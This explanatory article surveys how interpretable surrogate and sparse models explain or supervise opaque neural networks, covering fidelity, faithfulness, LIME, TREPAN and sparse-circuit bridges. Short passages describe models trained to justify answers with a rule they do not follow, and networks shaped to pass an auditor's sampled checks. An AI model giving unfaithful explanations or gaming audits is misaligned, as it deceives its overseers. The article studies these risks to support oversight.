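# Using interpretable "glass box" models to explain or supervise opaque "black box" networks

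## What does it mean for a glass-box model to explain or supervise a black box?

Machine-learning researchers sometimes pair a black-box model, which people cannot read, with a readable glass-box model for the same task. In some proposals, the glass box explains the black box by imitating it closely enough that a person can study the imitation instead. In others, the glass box supervises the black box, and training penalizes the black box for departing from it. Most of the experiments so far are small.

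Here, a black-box model is one whose computation people cannot follow even when they can see every number in it. Large neural networks are the usual example. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Reading its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would not have revealed that. The survey also counts systems whose owners keep the logic secret, such as COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that an offender will reoffend. Secrecy is a different problem because an owner can end it by publishing the system, whereas a large language model is still a black box after its weights are public.

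A glass-box model is designed so that people can read how it reaches its outputs. For example, a short decision tree for loans might refuse applicants with incomes below £30,000, refuse any others who missed a payment in the past year, and approve the rest. Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, rules and linear models as the recognised kinds, and *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) adds generalized additive models (GAMs), which give each input its own curve and add up the results. Size matters as much as form because nobody can read a tree with ten thousand branches, so researchers often use tree depth or the number of rules as a rough measure of readability.

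Neural networks can be glass boxes too, up to a point. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, leaving as few as about one in a thousand nonzero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In one model they found the circuit, or small set of parts, that closes a string with the right quotation mark. It has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and a later component copies the second neuron's value to the place where the closing mark belongs. Working out a circuit like this took a researcher roughly a day, and the team did it for three tasks.

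### Why keep two models

If the interpretable model works well enough, it seems odd to keep the black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people in fields like criminal justice and healthcare should design interpretable models from the start instead of trying to explain black boxes, which is likely to perpetuate bad practice.

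The usual reply is that opaque models often predict better. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) accepts Rudin's preference for interpretable models where it is feasible, but argues that in many situations it is not. The difference in accuracy varies widely. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and a GAM trained on the same outcomes reached 0.900. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) That gap of 0.017 is real, but many people would accept it in a courtroom or a clinic to have an interpretable model.

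Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse language models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation, in training and in use, than ordinary dense models of comparable ability, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a less restrictive design, Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that passes its predictions through a layer of concepts with human-readable names. It comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that had 2 to 16 times more training compute. But the concept layer contains only 4% of the parameters, and the team does not claim that people can understand the rest.

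Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model instead of explaining a black box looks right when the stakes are high and the interpretable model performs nearly as well. When no interpretable model comes close, the choice is between pairing one with the black box and having no interpretable model at all.

### Three arrangements

Call the black box *f* and the glass box *g*. What distinguishes the arrangements is which of the two is allowed to change.

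In explanation, the glass-box model *g* is fitted to the black box *f*, which stays unchanged, so a poor fit makes the explanation bad but doesn't make the black box worse. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) formalises this with two quantities. L(g, f, A) measures how badly *g* approximates *f* on a region A of the possible inputs, and Ω(g) measures the complexity of *g*, such as its number of rules or nonzero weights. An explanation is a model with a small Ω that brings L close to its minimum. It is global if A contains every possible input and local if A is the neighbourhood of a single case. A glass-box model that imitates a black box in this way is called a surrogate.

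In supervision the glass box comes first and then stays frozen, and the black box trains on a sum of two terms:

training loss = task loss + λ × disagreement between *f* and *g*

The designer chooses λ, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training. As λ grows, *f* becomes a copy of *g*, including its mistakes, and loses the extra accuracy that justified using a black box. A useful λ has to be somewhere in between, or the penalty has to apply only where people trust *g* more than they trust *f*.

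The remaining option is to train both models at once. *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization With Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services* (2025) does this with ordinary feed-forward networks and a global surrogate, and measures closeness as the average squared difference between the two models' outputs. It also tests the more common sequence, in which the surrogate is trained after the black box. Joint training can reduce the difference by making the surrogate better at imitation or by making the black box simpler and easier to imitate, and the measure does not distinguish between the two.

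The disagreement term is called alignment loss, but it measures only how much the two models disagree, not whether their aims fit what people want, which is the usual meaning of "alignment" in AI safety. Two models could have an alignment loss of zero and both recommend refusing loans to everyone with a particular surname.

### Agreement, and what it leaves open

Two models can agree in their outputs or in their internal states. Outputs are simple to compare by giving both models the same input. Internal states are harder to compare because the models rarely have the same number of parts, and someone has to propose which parts correspond. One way to do this is with bridges, which are learned maps between the internal activations of two networks. Interchange interventions can then test whether a proposed correspondence holds by swapping an internal value from a run on one input into a run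 on another.

Fidelity is how often, or how closely, one model reproduces another's outputs. Researchers calculate it like accuracy, but they compare the surrogate's outputs with the black box's instead of with the correct answers, so a surrogate with perfect fidelity repeats every error the black box makes. Faithfulness is whether an explanation describes the computation that produced the output. Some researchers use the two terms interchangeably, but a surrogate can match every output of the black box without describing any of the computation that produced them.

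Suppose a bank's network approves every applicant from the north of the city and refuses everyone else. In the bank's records, every northern applicant earns more than £30,000 and no southern applicant does. An analyst fits a one-question decision tree to the network's decisions and gets "approve if income exceeds £30,000". The tree agrees with the network on every record, so its fidelity is 100%, but the explanation is false because the network never uses income. An application from a southerner earning £50,000 would reveal the error, since the tree would approve it and the network would refuse it.

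More data would have helped the bank, but it does not always help. Suppose one program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and another calculates n(n+1)/2. Their outputs match for every n, so comparing outputs cannot show that only the first program keeps a running total.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) points out that researchers who use fidelity to test faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The paper does not defend this assumption, and the two adding programs are a counterexample. An explanation that yields different decisions from the model it explains must be wrong somewhere, so low fidelity counts against an explanation, but high fidelity does not show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing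 people find an explanation. They suggest that the worst case may be a judge reading a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending score.

Testing whether an explanation is faithful therefore requires altering an input or internal value and observing the output. Madsen and colleagues set two conditions. The explanation must predict, to within a stated tolerance, how the output will change, and the alteration must be of a kind that occurred in the model's training data. The bank's tree fails the first condition because it wrongly implies that a raise from £20,000 to £40,000 would change a southern applicant's result. Testing that raise would not meet the second condition, because the training data included no southerners on £40,000. An analyst who tried it could not be sure whether the output reflected the network's normal rule or a guess about an unfamiliar kind of applicant.

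An explanation is easier to check when the black box's behavior is already known. During work on *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, a coding error reversed every small linear model produced by LIME, a popular tool for local explanations. The surrogates then predicted that the black box's output would move in the wrong direction, and their fidelity fell below that of always guessing the average. The fix included a permanent test that runs LIME on a black box whose output is known to rise with one feature and checks that the explanation shows the same increase. This kind of check is about as clear as any, but it requires a black box whose mechanism someone already knows.

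### The measures

Four measures recur in the experiments.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, averaged over many examples. A probability of 1 scores 0, one half scores 0.69 and one tenth scores 2.3. Gao and colleagues look for the smallest circuit that can perform a task with a target cross-entropy of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% on the correct answer.

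Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two models' probabilities without needing to know the right answer. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible outputs, where p is an output's probability under one model and q is its probability under the other. If the black box gives two options 90% and 10% and the glass box gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping the models gives 0.51, so the direction of the comparison matters. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical, even if both models are wrong, and positive otherwise.

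For internal states, which are lists of numbers rather than probabilities, researchers use normalised mean squared error. They average the squared differences between predicted and actual values, then divide by a measure of how large or how variable the actual values are. The division is needed because an average squared error of 0.04 is excellent when the values have a variance of 4 but useless when their variance is 0.04. When the divisor is the variance, a score of 0 means a perfect match and 1 means the predictions are no better than always predicting the average.

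Ablation is an experiment in which the researcher replaces one part's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and measures how much worse the network does. Gao and colleagues use the average. Their model could still do the task when they ablated everything outside a circuit, but it did much worse when they ablated only the circuit. They do not treat this as conclusive, and their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test that replaces the supposedly irrelevant parts with values from other inputs.

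### What the 2026 survey covers

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026; a different Gao) reviews language models that are readable by design. Its opening diagram labels these "Glass-Box Model" and contrasts them with applying external tools to a finished network. Under the review's causal criterion, a method is intrinsic if its readable components lie on the path of computation, so that changing them changes the output. A surrogate beside a black box fails this test because editing the surrogate does not change the black box's output.

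The survey sorts intrinsically interpretable designs into five families. Some build the model from simple mathematical pieces, as GAMs do. Some make it work through human concepts; in the strict form, the concept bottleneck model, the prediction depends only on a layer of named concepts. Others split the internal representation into separate strands, divide the work among specialised modules, or use sparsity to push a standard network towards small, separable circuits. Each has a drawback, usually less expressive power or harder training. Many concept models recover accuracy by adding a side channel that carries information outside the named concepts. The survey still counts these as intrinsically interpretable but acknowledges that they are less transparent. It adds that most of the designs have been tested only at small or moderate scale, though Steerling-8B appeared after the review closed.

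Their closing discussion covers scale, training cost, the trade-off between interpretability and expressive power, how to define and evaluate interpretability, and combining readable designs with after-the-fact analysis. It does not cover using glass-box models to supervise opaque ones. The last topic is the closest, where they suggest that external tools could stress-test readable models and that readable structure could make those tools more reliable.

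They also mention OpenAI's weight-sparse work as an example of training sparse and dense models jointly. In the OpenAI paper, however, the dense model already exists, and the sparse model and its bridges are trained to match it. This makes it explanation in the sense above, with the two models agreeing internally as well as in their outputs.

### Two questions for any such scheme

Using a glass-box model to explain or supervise a black box depends on whether the two models agree, including on untested inputs, and whether the explanation the glass box provides of its own workings is true.

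The second question gets much less attention, perhaps because the name "glass box" seems to imply the answer. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* calls glass-box models' explanations "lossless", meaning that they perfectly reflect the models' internal logic. That is fair for a three-line decision tree, but Jacovi and Goldberg warn that in general "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights some words more than others. Researchers took the weights to be built-in explanations, but later work cast doubt on that.

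An explanation can also be deliberately false. In one set-up in *Pando* (2026), researchers trained models to follow one decision rule but justify each answer with another, which used entirely different input fields. Unintended errors may be harder to notice. Madsen and colleagues describe a concept labeled "sports" that also encodes information about gender. Its numerical contribution to the output can be exactly right even though its label is incomplete. A black box trained to agree with a glass box that uses this concept could also learn the gender signal, which anyone reading the glass box would mistake for reliance on sports.

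## What can a transparent copy of a network's outputs tell us?

An analyst can build a transparent copy of a network, called a surrogate, without seeing inside the network. Suppose a lender wants to explain a network that predicts which borrowers will default. The analyst records the network's predictions for 10,000 past applications and fits a small decision tree to those predictions, ignoring whether the borrowers defaulted. The analyst then runs 2,000 new applications through both models. If the tree and the network agree on 1,860 of them, the tree's fidelity, or rate of agreement with the network, is 93%.

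The fresh applications are needed because a tree with enough branches can memorise any set of answers. The choice of inputs matters too, since the 93% holds only for applications like the ones in the test. A set of if-then rules or a linear model can take the tree's place. (Engineers use the word differently. As Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, point out, their surrogates are fast emulators of slow simulations, and are often opaque themselves.)

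### Copying the whole network

The method dates from the 1990s, when Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced an algorithm called TREPAN. Ordinary tree-learning algorithms run short of data in the lower branches, because every question in the tree splits the examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating more examples. If a branch covers only patients over 60 with high cholesterol, it creates artificial patients of that kind, collects the network's answers for them, and uses at least 1,000 cases to choose the next question.

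It also decides which branch to extend first by calculating

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the branch, and fidelity covers those inputs alone. A branch that receives 30% of inputs and agrees on 80% of them scores 0.06. One that receives 5% and agrees on half scores 0.025, so it waits. Craven and Shavlik stopped each tree at 15 questions and tested it on held-out examples:

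| Task | Network accuracy | Accuracy of a tree fitted to the real data (C4.5 algorithm) | Accuracy of the TREPAN tree | Fidelity of the TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

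The trees that learned from the networks beat the trees that learned from the real answers on all four tasks, probably because the networks could label an unlimited supply of examples. The difference on promoters was not statistically significant. The TREPAN trees had 9 to 12 questions on average, while the ordinary tree for protein-coding DNA had 155. Counting questions exaggerates the difference in size somewhat, because one TREPAN question can combine several conditions, as in "do at least three of these five conditions hold?" The networks were tiny, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units.

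TREPAN draws each feature of its invented examples separately, so it can combine values that never occur together in a real patient. Part of the tree may then describe how the network responds to patients who could not exist.

### Copying one neighbourhood

A dozen questions cannot reproduce a large network on every input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, settled for less with LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single input. To explain why a classifier gave a message a certain label, LIME deletes random sets of words from the message and records the classifier's output for each altered version. It then fits a linear model, limited to a fixed number of words, that minimises

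Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here *f* is the classifier, *g* the linear model, x the original message and z an altered version. D measures how far z is from x, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A version at distance σ counts 37% as much as the original, and one at distance 2σ counts about 2%. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. A word with a large positive coefficient pushes the classifier towards the label. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

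In a well-known example, a classifier separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's surrogate showed that the classifier relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". Ribeiro and colleagues then found that "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and that 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy test could not expose this problem because the held-out messages came from the same collection. Surrogates are most useful when, as here, they give researchers a lead to check against the data.

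A local copy that fits well around one input may not fit well elsewhere, because a word that decides one message may be irrelevant to the next. If the classifier's behavior changes sharply within the neighborhood, no linear model will fit even there. Greying out patches also won't reveal that a network labels every sepia photograph "retro", because the color is in every patch. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) warns that LIME may be unsuitable where the law requires a complete explanation of a decision.

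### Rules evolved from a network

LIME's explanation of the same input can also change from one random sample to another. Partly for that reason, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, went back to copying the whole network. They trained small networks, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, on three datasets covering breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They then evolved sets of if-then rules to imitate each network. They recombined and mutated a population of 100 rule sets over 200 generations, scoring each set by the share of the network's outputs it reproduced. For comparison, they ran the same kind of evolution with the true diagnoses as the target, a method called EVOTER.

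Rule sets trained only to imitate the network averaged between 39 and 197 conditions, too many for a clinician to read. When the team also rewarded brevity, the averages fell to between 1.5 and 13.9, and accuracy barely dropped. In one breast cancer test, rule sets averaging 1.5 conditions got 94.7% of diagnoses right.

Kodavanti and colleagues trained on patients whose measurements fell in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data, and kept the extreme patients for a separate test. The longer rule sets beat the network in seven of nine comparisons on the extreme patients. The widest gap was on breast cancer, where the rules scored 90.9% and the network 75.9%. The team suggests that the rules had captured general principles while the network had fitted noise.

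That may be so, but it makes the rules a poor copy of the network. If two models differ by 15 percentage points in accuracy on the same patients, they must disagree on at least 15% of them, so the rules' fidelity there was at most 85%. Kodavanti and colleagues used agreement with the network to steer the evolution, but their results tables give accuracy against the true diagnoses. The tables are decent evidence that short rules can diagnose these conditions, but much weaker evidence that the rules explain the network.

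It is also unclear how much the network contributed. Across ordinary and extreme patients, long rule sets learned from the network beat long ones learned from the diagnoses in 15 of 18 comparisons. Among the short rule sets, the only readable ones, those learned from the network did better in 8 of 18. A hospital that has the data could apparently learn its rules without the network.

Some organisations no longer have the data, so the team also tested rules evolved without it. They generated random inputs within each feature's range, labeled them with the network, and evolved rules from those. Accuracy fell by up to 7.5 percentage points. They attribute this to random inputs often landing where the network saw little training data and gives poor answers, which the rules then reproduce. Reproducing poor answers is a defect in a diagnostic tool, but an auditor who wants to know how the network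 behaves would want to see them.

### When the readable model takes over

Seo and Li's *Explainable machine learning by SEE-Net* (2024) uses a deep network only as a teacher. In the first stage of training, the deep network learns the task, and SEE-Net sorts the inputs by the activity in the network's hidden layers, forming at most six groups in their experiments. The idea is that many deep networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the output is a weighted sum within a small enough region of inputs, so a separate linear model for each group might be enough.

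In the second stage, a readable model learns to assign inputs to those groups with logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) and to make predictions with one linear model per group. Its training loss is

prediction loss + λ × K(w‖v)

where w is the deep network's probabilities for the groups, v is the readable model's, and K is the KL divergence between them. Seo and Li then discard the deep network, and the readable model makes all the predictions.

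SEE-Net reached an AUC of 0.999 on handwritten digits, the same as a deep network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, it scored 0.775, against 0.849 for the best standard network. On the two clinical datasets, it scored 0.761 for melanoma survival and 0.778 for Parkinson's disease, against 0.739 and 0.765 for logistic regression. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.34 and 0.43). Seo and Li write that SEE-Net beats logistic regression consistently and by a notable margin, but their tests support that only for the digits.

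How readable the result is depends on the data. For the clinical datasets, the linear models use the original variables, such as age and tumor status. For photographs of flowers, they use 384 numbers that are much harder to put into words. Each number is the strongest response of one of 128 learned image filters to the red, green or blue part of the picture.

Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, take the features that a language model computes just before its output and feed them to a classic method, such as a decision tree or a search for the most similar training examples. On two text-classification tasks, the classic methods did about as well as the original models in most comparisons. Su and colleagues state that the resulting explanations describe the classic method's decisions, which can differ from the original model's.

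In SEE-Net and wrapper boxes, the readable part makes the decision, so these methods reveal little about the black box. Accuracy is the relevant measure if a readable model will replace a network, while fidelity, or how closely the model matches the network's outputs, is the relevant one if it will explain the network. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

### What a close fit leaves out

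Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured both on the same models. The surrogate is the simplest available, a linear model *g* fitted to the predictions of a network *f*, and the "linearity score" is

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. This λ is unrelated to the weight in a training loss. The score is an R², the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the linear copy reproduces. It equals one minus the normalised mean squared error, so a score of 1 means a perfect copy. The formula does not use the true answers.

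In Eshbaugh's test on a dataset of medical insurance costs, the copy matched the network closely, with a score of 0.9186, but it predicted the actual costs less accurately than a linear model fitted directly to them. Measured against the actual costs, the copy had an R² of 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the linear model and 0.87 for the network.

The linear copy could not keep the network's advantage, because no linear model can beat the best linear model of the data. Whatever lifted the network from 0.78 to 0.87 was nonlinear and had to be in the 8% that the copy missed. For instance, smoking might raise costs much more for heavier people. A linear model cannot represent that interaction, which might account for only a small part of the variation in predictions. An insurer who read the copy would learn the ordinary trends but not what made the network more accurate.

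More surprisingly, the copy did worse than the directly fitted linear model. With enough data, the best linear copy of a network and the best linear model of the truth are identical unless the network's errors follow a linear trend. A drop from 0.78 to 0.67 would mean that such a trend accounted for 0.11 of the 0.13 that the network failed to explain, and a simple correction would have removed it. A small test set or a badly fitted copy seems at least as likely an explanation, so the comparison between the copy and the network is safer to rely on.

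Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only homes in the middle 80% of the income range. The linearity score was about 0.65 both for those homes and for the richest tenth. In the middle range the copy's typical error was much larger than the network's (0.72 against 0.52), but among the richest tenth the copy's error was smaller (0.84 against 0.93). The score alone could not have shown an analyst which model was more accurate in either group. The experiments were small, with three datasets and networks of one or two hidden layers, but the point about the formula does not depend on scale.

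*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) makes a more general argument, which applies even to a perfect explanation. Scientists often train a network on some phenomenon, explain the network, and treat the explanation as a finding about the phenomenon. Oh and Jin argue that reliability compares the network's predictions with what happened, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the network. Neither considers what causes the phenomenon, so improving them cannot establish that the network reaches its answers through the same process that produces the phenomenon. A barometer predicts storms, but a complete description of its spring and dial would not explain the weather. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can suggest hypotheses, provided that researchers then test them against theory or by experiment.

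### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin draws a harsher conclusion from the gap between copy and network, claiming that explanations "must be wrong". She argues that an explanation is wrong wherever it disagrees with the network, and that if it never disagreed, the network would be unnecessary because people could use the readable explanation instead. A copy that agrees 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and Rudin argues that people who don't know whether an explanation is correct can trust neither it nor the model it explains.

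Anyone with access to both models can partly answer the complaint about the missing tenth by running them on the case at hand and checking whether they agree. But they may agree for different reasons, as Rudin's best example shows. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. In American data, both are correlated with race, so a copy could imitate such a model quite well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS. It fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS may not use race at all beyond its correlation with the other factors. If so, ProPublica's account of how COMPAS works is false, though COMPAS could still be unfair. Rudin suggests calling such copies "summaries of predictions"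 instead of explanations, a simple change that would prevent a good deal of confusion.

Rudin is right that a perfect copy makes the network redundant. She reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. But her claim doesn't settle whether an imperfect copy is worth having when nobody has a perfect readable one.

*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) offers the best defence of imperfect surrogates. It compares them to idealised scientific models, which misrepresent their subject on purpose and still help people understand it. If the comparison holds, a surrogate can help people understand a network without matching all its outputs or using a similar algorithm.

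It is hard to tell a helpful distortion from a harmful one. *SIDEs* (2024) contrasts the ideal gas law, an accepted simplification, with a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the Dutch model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms traveled much further. This overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the modelers later removed the assumption. Both models contain falsehoods, but the Dutch one distorted the comparison people were using it to make. By that standard, a surrogate that ignores a few rare exceptions may be fine for describing a network's general behavior, but one that substitutes race for criminal history is useless for finding out whether the network uses race.

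*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that glass-box models simplify the world just as surrogates simplify a network. The comparison only partly holds, because when a glass-box model makes a decision, its rules are the actual reason for that decision, however crudely they describe the world. A surrogate's rules only approximate the network that made the decision.

There is some evidence that inexact explanations help people. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system highlighted the relevant parts of the X-ray, though highlighting is not a surrogate. The paper also cites Wang and Yin, who found that explanations made people better at predicting how a model's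 output would change with its input. But in another study it cites, explanations with no content produced about as much trust as real ones, and in a third, teams did worse with explanations than without them.

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that people can only explain an old or inaccessible system after the fact. Fleisher's reply shows that an inexact copy can be worth having. Whoever offers the copy still has to show that its errors do not affect the question at hand, and a single fidelity figure is not enough to show this.

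### Outside the sampled inputs

The comparison with idealised science also assumes that the distortions are not meant to mislead, but an owner with something to hide may prefer a misleading copy. *SIDEs* lists manipulation among the standing criticisms of explanation methods. A materials science review, *Generating and leveraging explanations of AI/ML models in materials and manufacturing research*, reports that an attack can change an explanation drastically while barely changing the model's outputs.

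Output-only copies can mislead because an analyst fits and tests them on a sample, and nothing ensures that they match the network on other inputs. Suppose a tree agrees with the lender's network on 99% of 10,000 applications. If the 100 disagreements are all the applications from one village, the tree misdescribes every decision about that village, and the 99% figure doesn't show this. If the network's owner picks the sample, they could leave the village out and report perfect fidelity. They could also train the network to agree with the copy on the inputs that an auditor is likely to try.

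Auditors can make it harder for a misleading copy to pass as faithful by choosing the inputs themselves, reporting fidelity separately for each group of people, and searching for inputs where the copy and the network disagree instead of relying on average agreement. These checks don't help if the network misbehaves only on a rare input that nobody tests, because the copy will match every answer the auditors collect.

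## How can a readable model be tied to an opaque one layer by layer?

A surrogate that copies only a network's outputs leaves out what happens between input and output. A stricter method makes the two models agree at many points in between, so that a researcher can stop one model partway through, translate its internal state into the other model's terms, and let the other model finish. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in November 2025, using one of their weight-sparse transformers as the readable model and an ordinary dense model as the opaque one. They connected the two with learned translators called bridges, and they describe the results as preliminary.

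The method relies on the structure of a transformer, the standard design for language models. The model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers, where each position is called a channel. The lists pass through a series of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP block (a small conventional neural network) processes each token separately. Each block computes an update from the lists and adds it to them. After the last block, the model turns the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

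### Training with very few connections

In a dense model, a neuron reads from and writes to almost every channel, and usually responds to many unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that the dense network approximates a much larger and tidier one by using each neuron for several purposes. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) deliberately produced a small example of this in *Sparse Transformer*. They built a five-layer model of children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block can be active at once, and most of the neurons they sampled had a recognisable meaning. They then trained a dense block to imitate a sparse one, and each dense neuron ended up mixing about 150 of the sparse neurons.

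Gao and colleagues tried to get the larger and tidier network directly, by making the model wide and allowing very few connections. They trained it normally, except that after each update they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix by absolute value and set the rest to zero. With a target of 1 in 1,000, a matrix of a million entries keeps 1,000. The optimiser still calculated updates for the zeroed entries, so a removed connection could return if its weight grew large enough to displace another.

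The model starts dense, and the number of permitted weights falls gradually over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The team also lets only about a quarter of the activations at each point be nonzero, and avoids leaving any neuron with fewer than four weights, since a neuron with none does nothing. A separate dense table records which token tends to follow which. The table is easy to read, and it means the sparse part doesn't have to use connections to memorise common pairs.

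Making the model sparser, by allowing fewer nonzero weights out of a fixed total, shrinks its circuits but raises its prediction error. If the number of nonzero weights stays fixed, a wider network has both smaller circuits and lower prediction error, probably because there are more places to put the same number of connections. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as an open problem.

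### How much smaller the circuits are

To test whether the sparse models are easier to read, the team wrote 20 small Python puzzles, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to choose between ".add" and "+=", depending on whether a variable defined earlier holds a set or a string.

To find the smallest circuit for each puzzle, an algorithm attaches an on/off switch to every part of the network and ablates the parts that are off. It adjusts the switches to minimise the error on the puzzle plus a penalty for every part left on. At any given level of error on the puzzles, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those the same search found in a dense model that predicted code equally well overall.

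In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the comparison with models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one on two tasks, which involved matching "he" or "she" and "him" or "her" to the right name. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models beat the dense one, and by a smaller margin. The main result therefore mostly holds outside Python, though Drori doubts that the circuit search always finds the computation the full model uses.

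### What reading a sparse model looks like

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is any single place where the network computes, reads or writes a number, and an edge is one nonzero weight. Suppose the input is the start of a print command whose text opens with a double quotation mark.

1. The first MLP block writes the values of the two quotation-mark neurons, "any quotation mark" and "double or single", into the opening token's list.
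2. Nothing relevant happens until an attention block ten layers later. In attention, the current token has a query, every token in the text so far has a key and a value, and the block collects values mainly from the tokens whose keys match the query. In this circuit the "any quotation mark" number is the key and the "double or single" number is the value.
3. The query at the current token is a constant positive number, so attention goes to the opening mark. The block copies its value forward, and the sign of that value decides which mark the model prints.

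Gao and colleagues tested the claim that the query is constant by replacing it with a fixed value on all kinds of Python text. This raised the model's average loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when the query was set to zero, so the constant accounts for most, but not quite all, of the query's contribution. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its two MLP neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the network. The team is optimistic that someone could have found the circuit by following edges, without starting from a puzzle.

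The other circuits are messier. In the puzzle of closing a list with one bracket or two, the network marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and treats a high enough average as a sign of nesting. The main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts the team left out of its simplified description have another 1,217. The team thinks this circuit would be hard to trace without the puzzle.

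Reading it did lead to predictions, though. The average of a fixed number of marks shrinks as the text grows, from 0.2 for two marks among 10 tokens to 0.04 for two among 50, so the model should fail on long nested lists. The full sparse model did start closing long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment also made it close a flat list with two brackets. Dense models of similar ability failed on long nested lists in the same way.

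A researcher found a weakness in how a sparse model counts brackets by reading the model, then saw the same weakness in dense models that had no connection to it. This is the most useful result for anyone hoping that a sparse model can explain a dense one, but it is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because other ways of counting brackets might also fail on long lists. Gao and colleagues also found that the same tokens are hard for sparse and dense models to predict, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different random starting points.

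Studying a few circuits does not show how readable the rest of the model is. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined individual weights on ordinary text instead of puzzles. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. In one of the models trained on stories, for example, removing a certain weight mainly affected predictions near words like "called", "shouted" and "voice". The researchers then tested each rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the performance lost by removing it, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%.

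| Model | Share of nonzero weights with a reliable short rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small public dense model | 0.4% |

The sparse models are clearly more readable, but even in the best one, about 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable short rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight does.

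### How bridges translate between the models

Gao and colleagues train a sparse model to match an already trained dense model. The sparse model has the same number of layers but can be much wider. There is a bridge before every attention block and every MLP block, so a model with 4 layers has 8 bridges.

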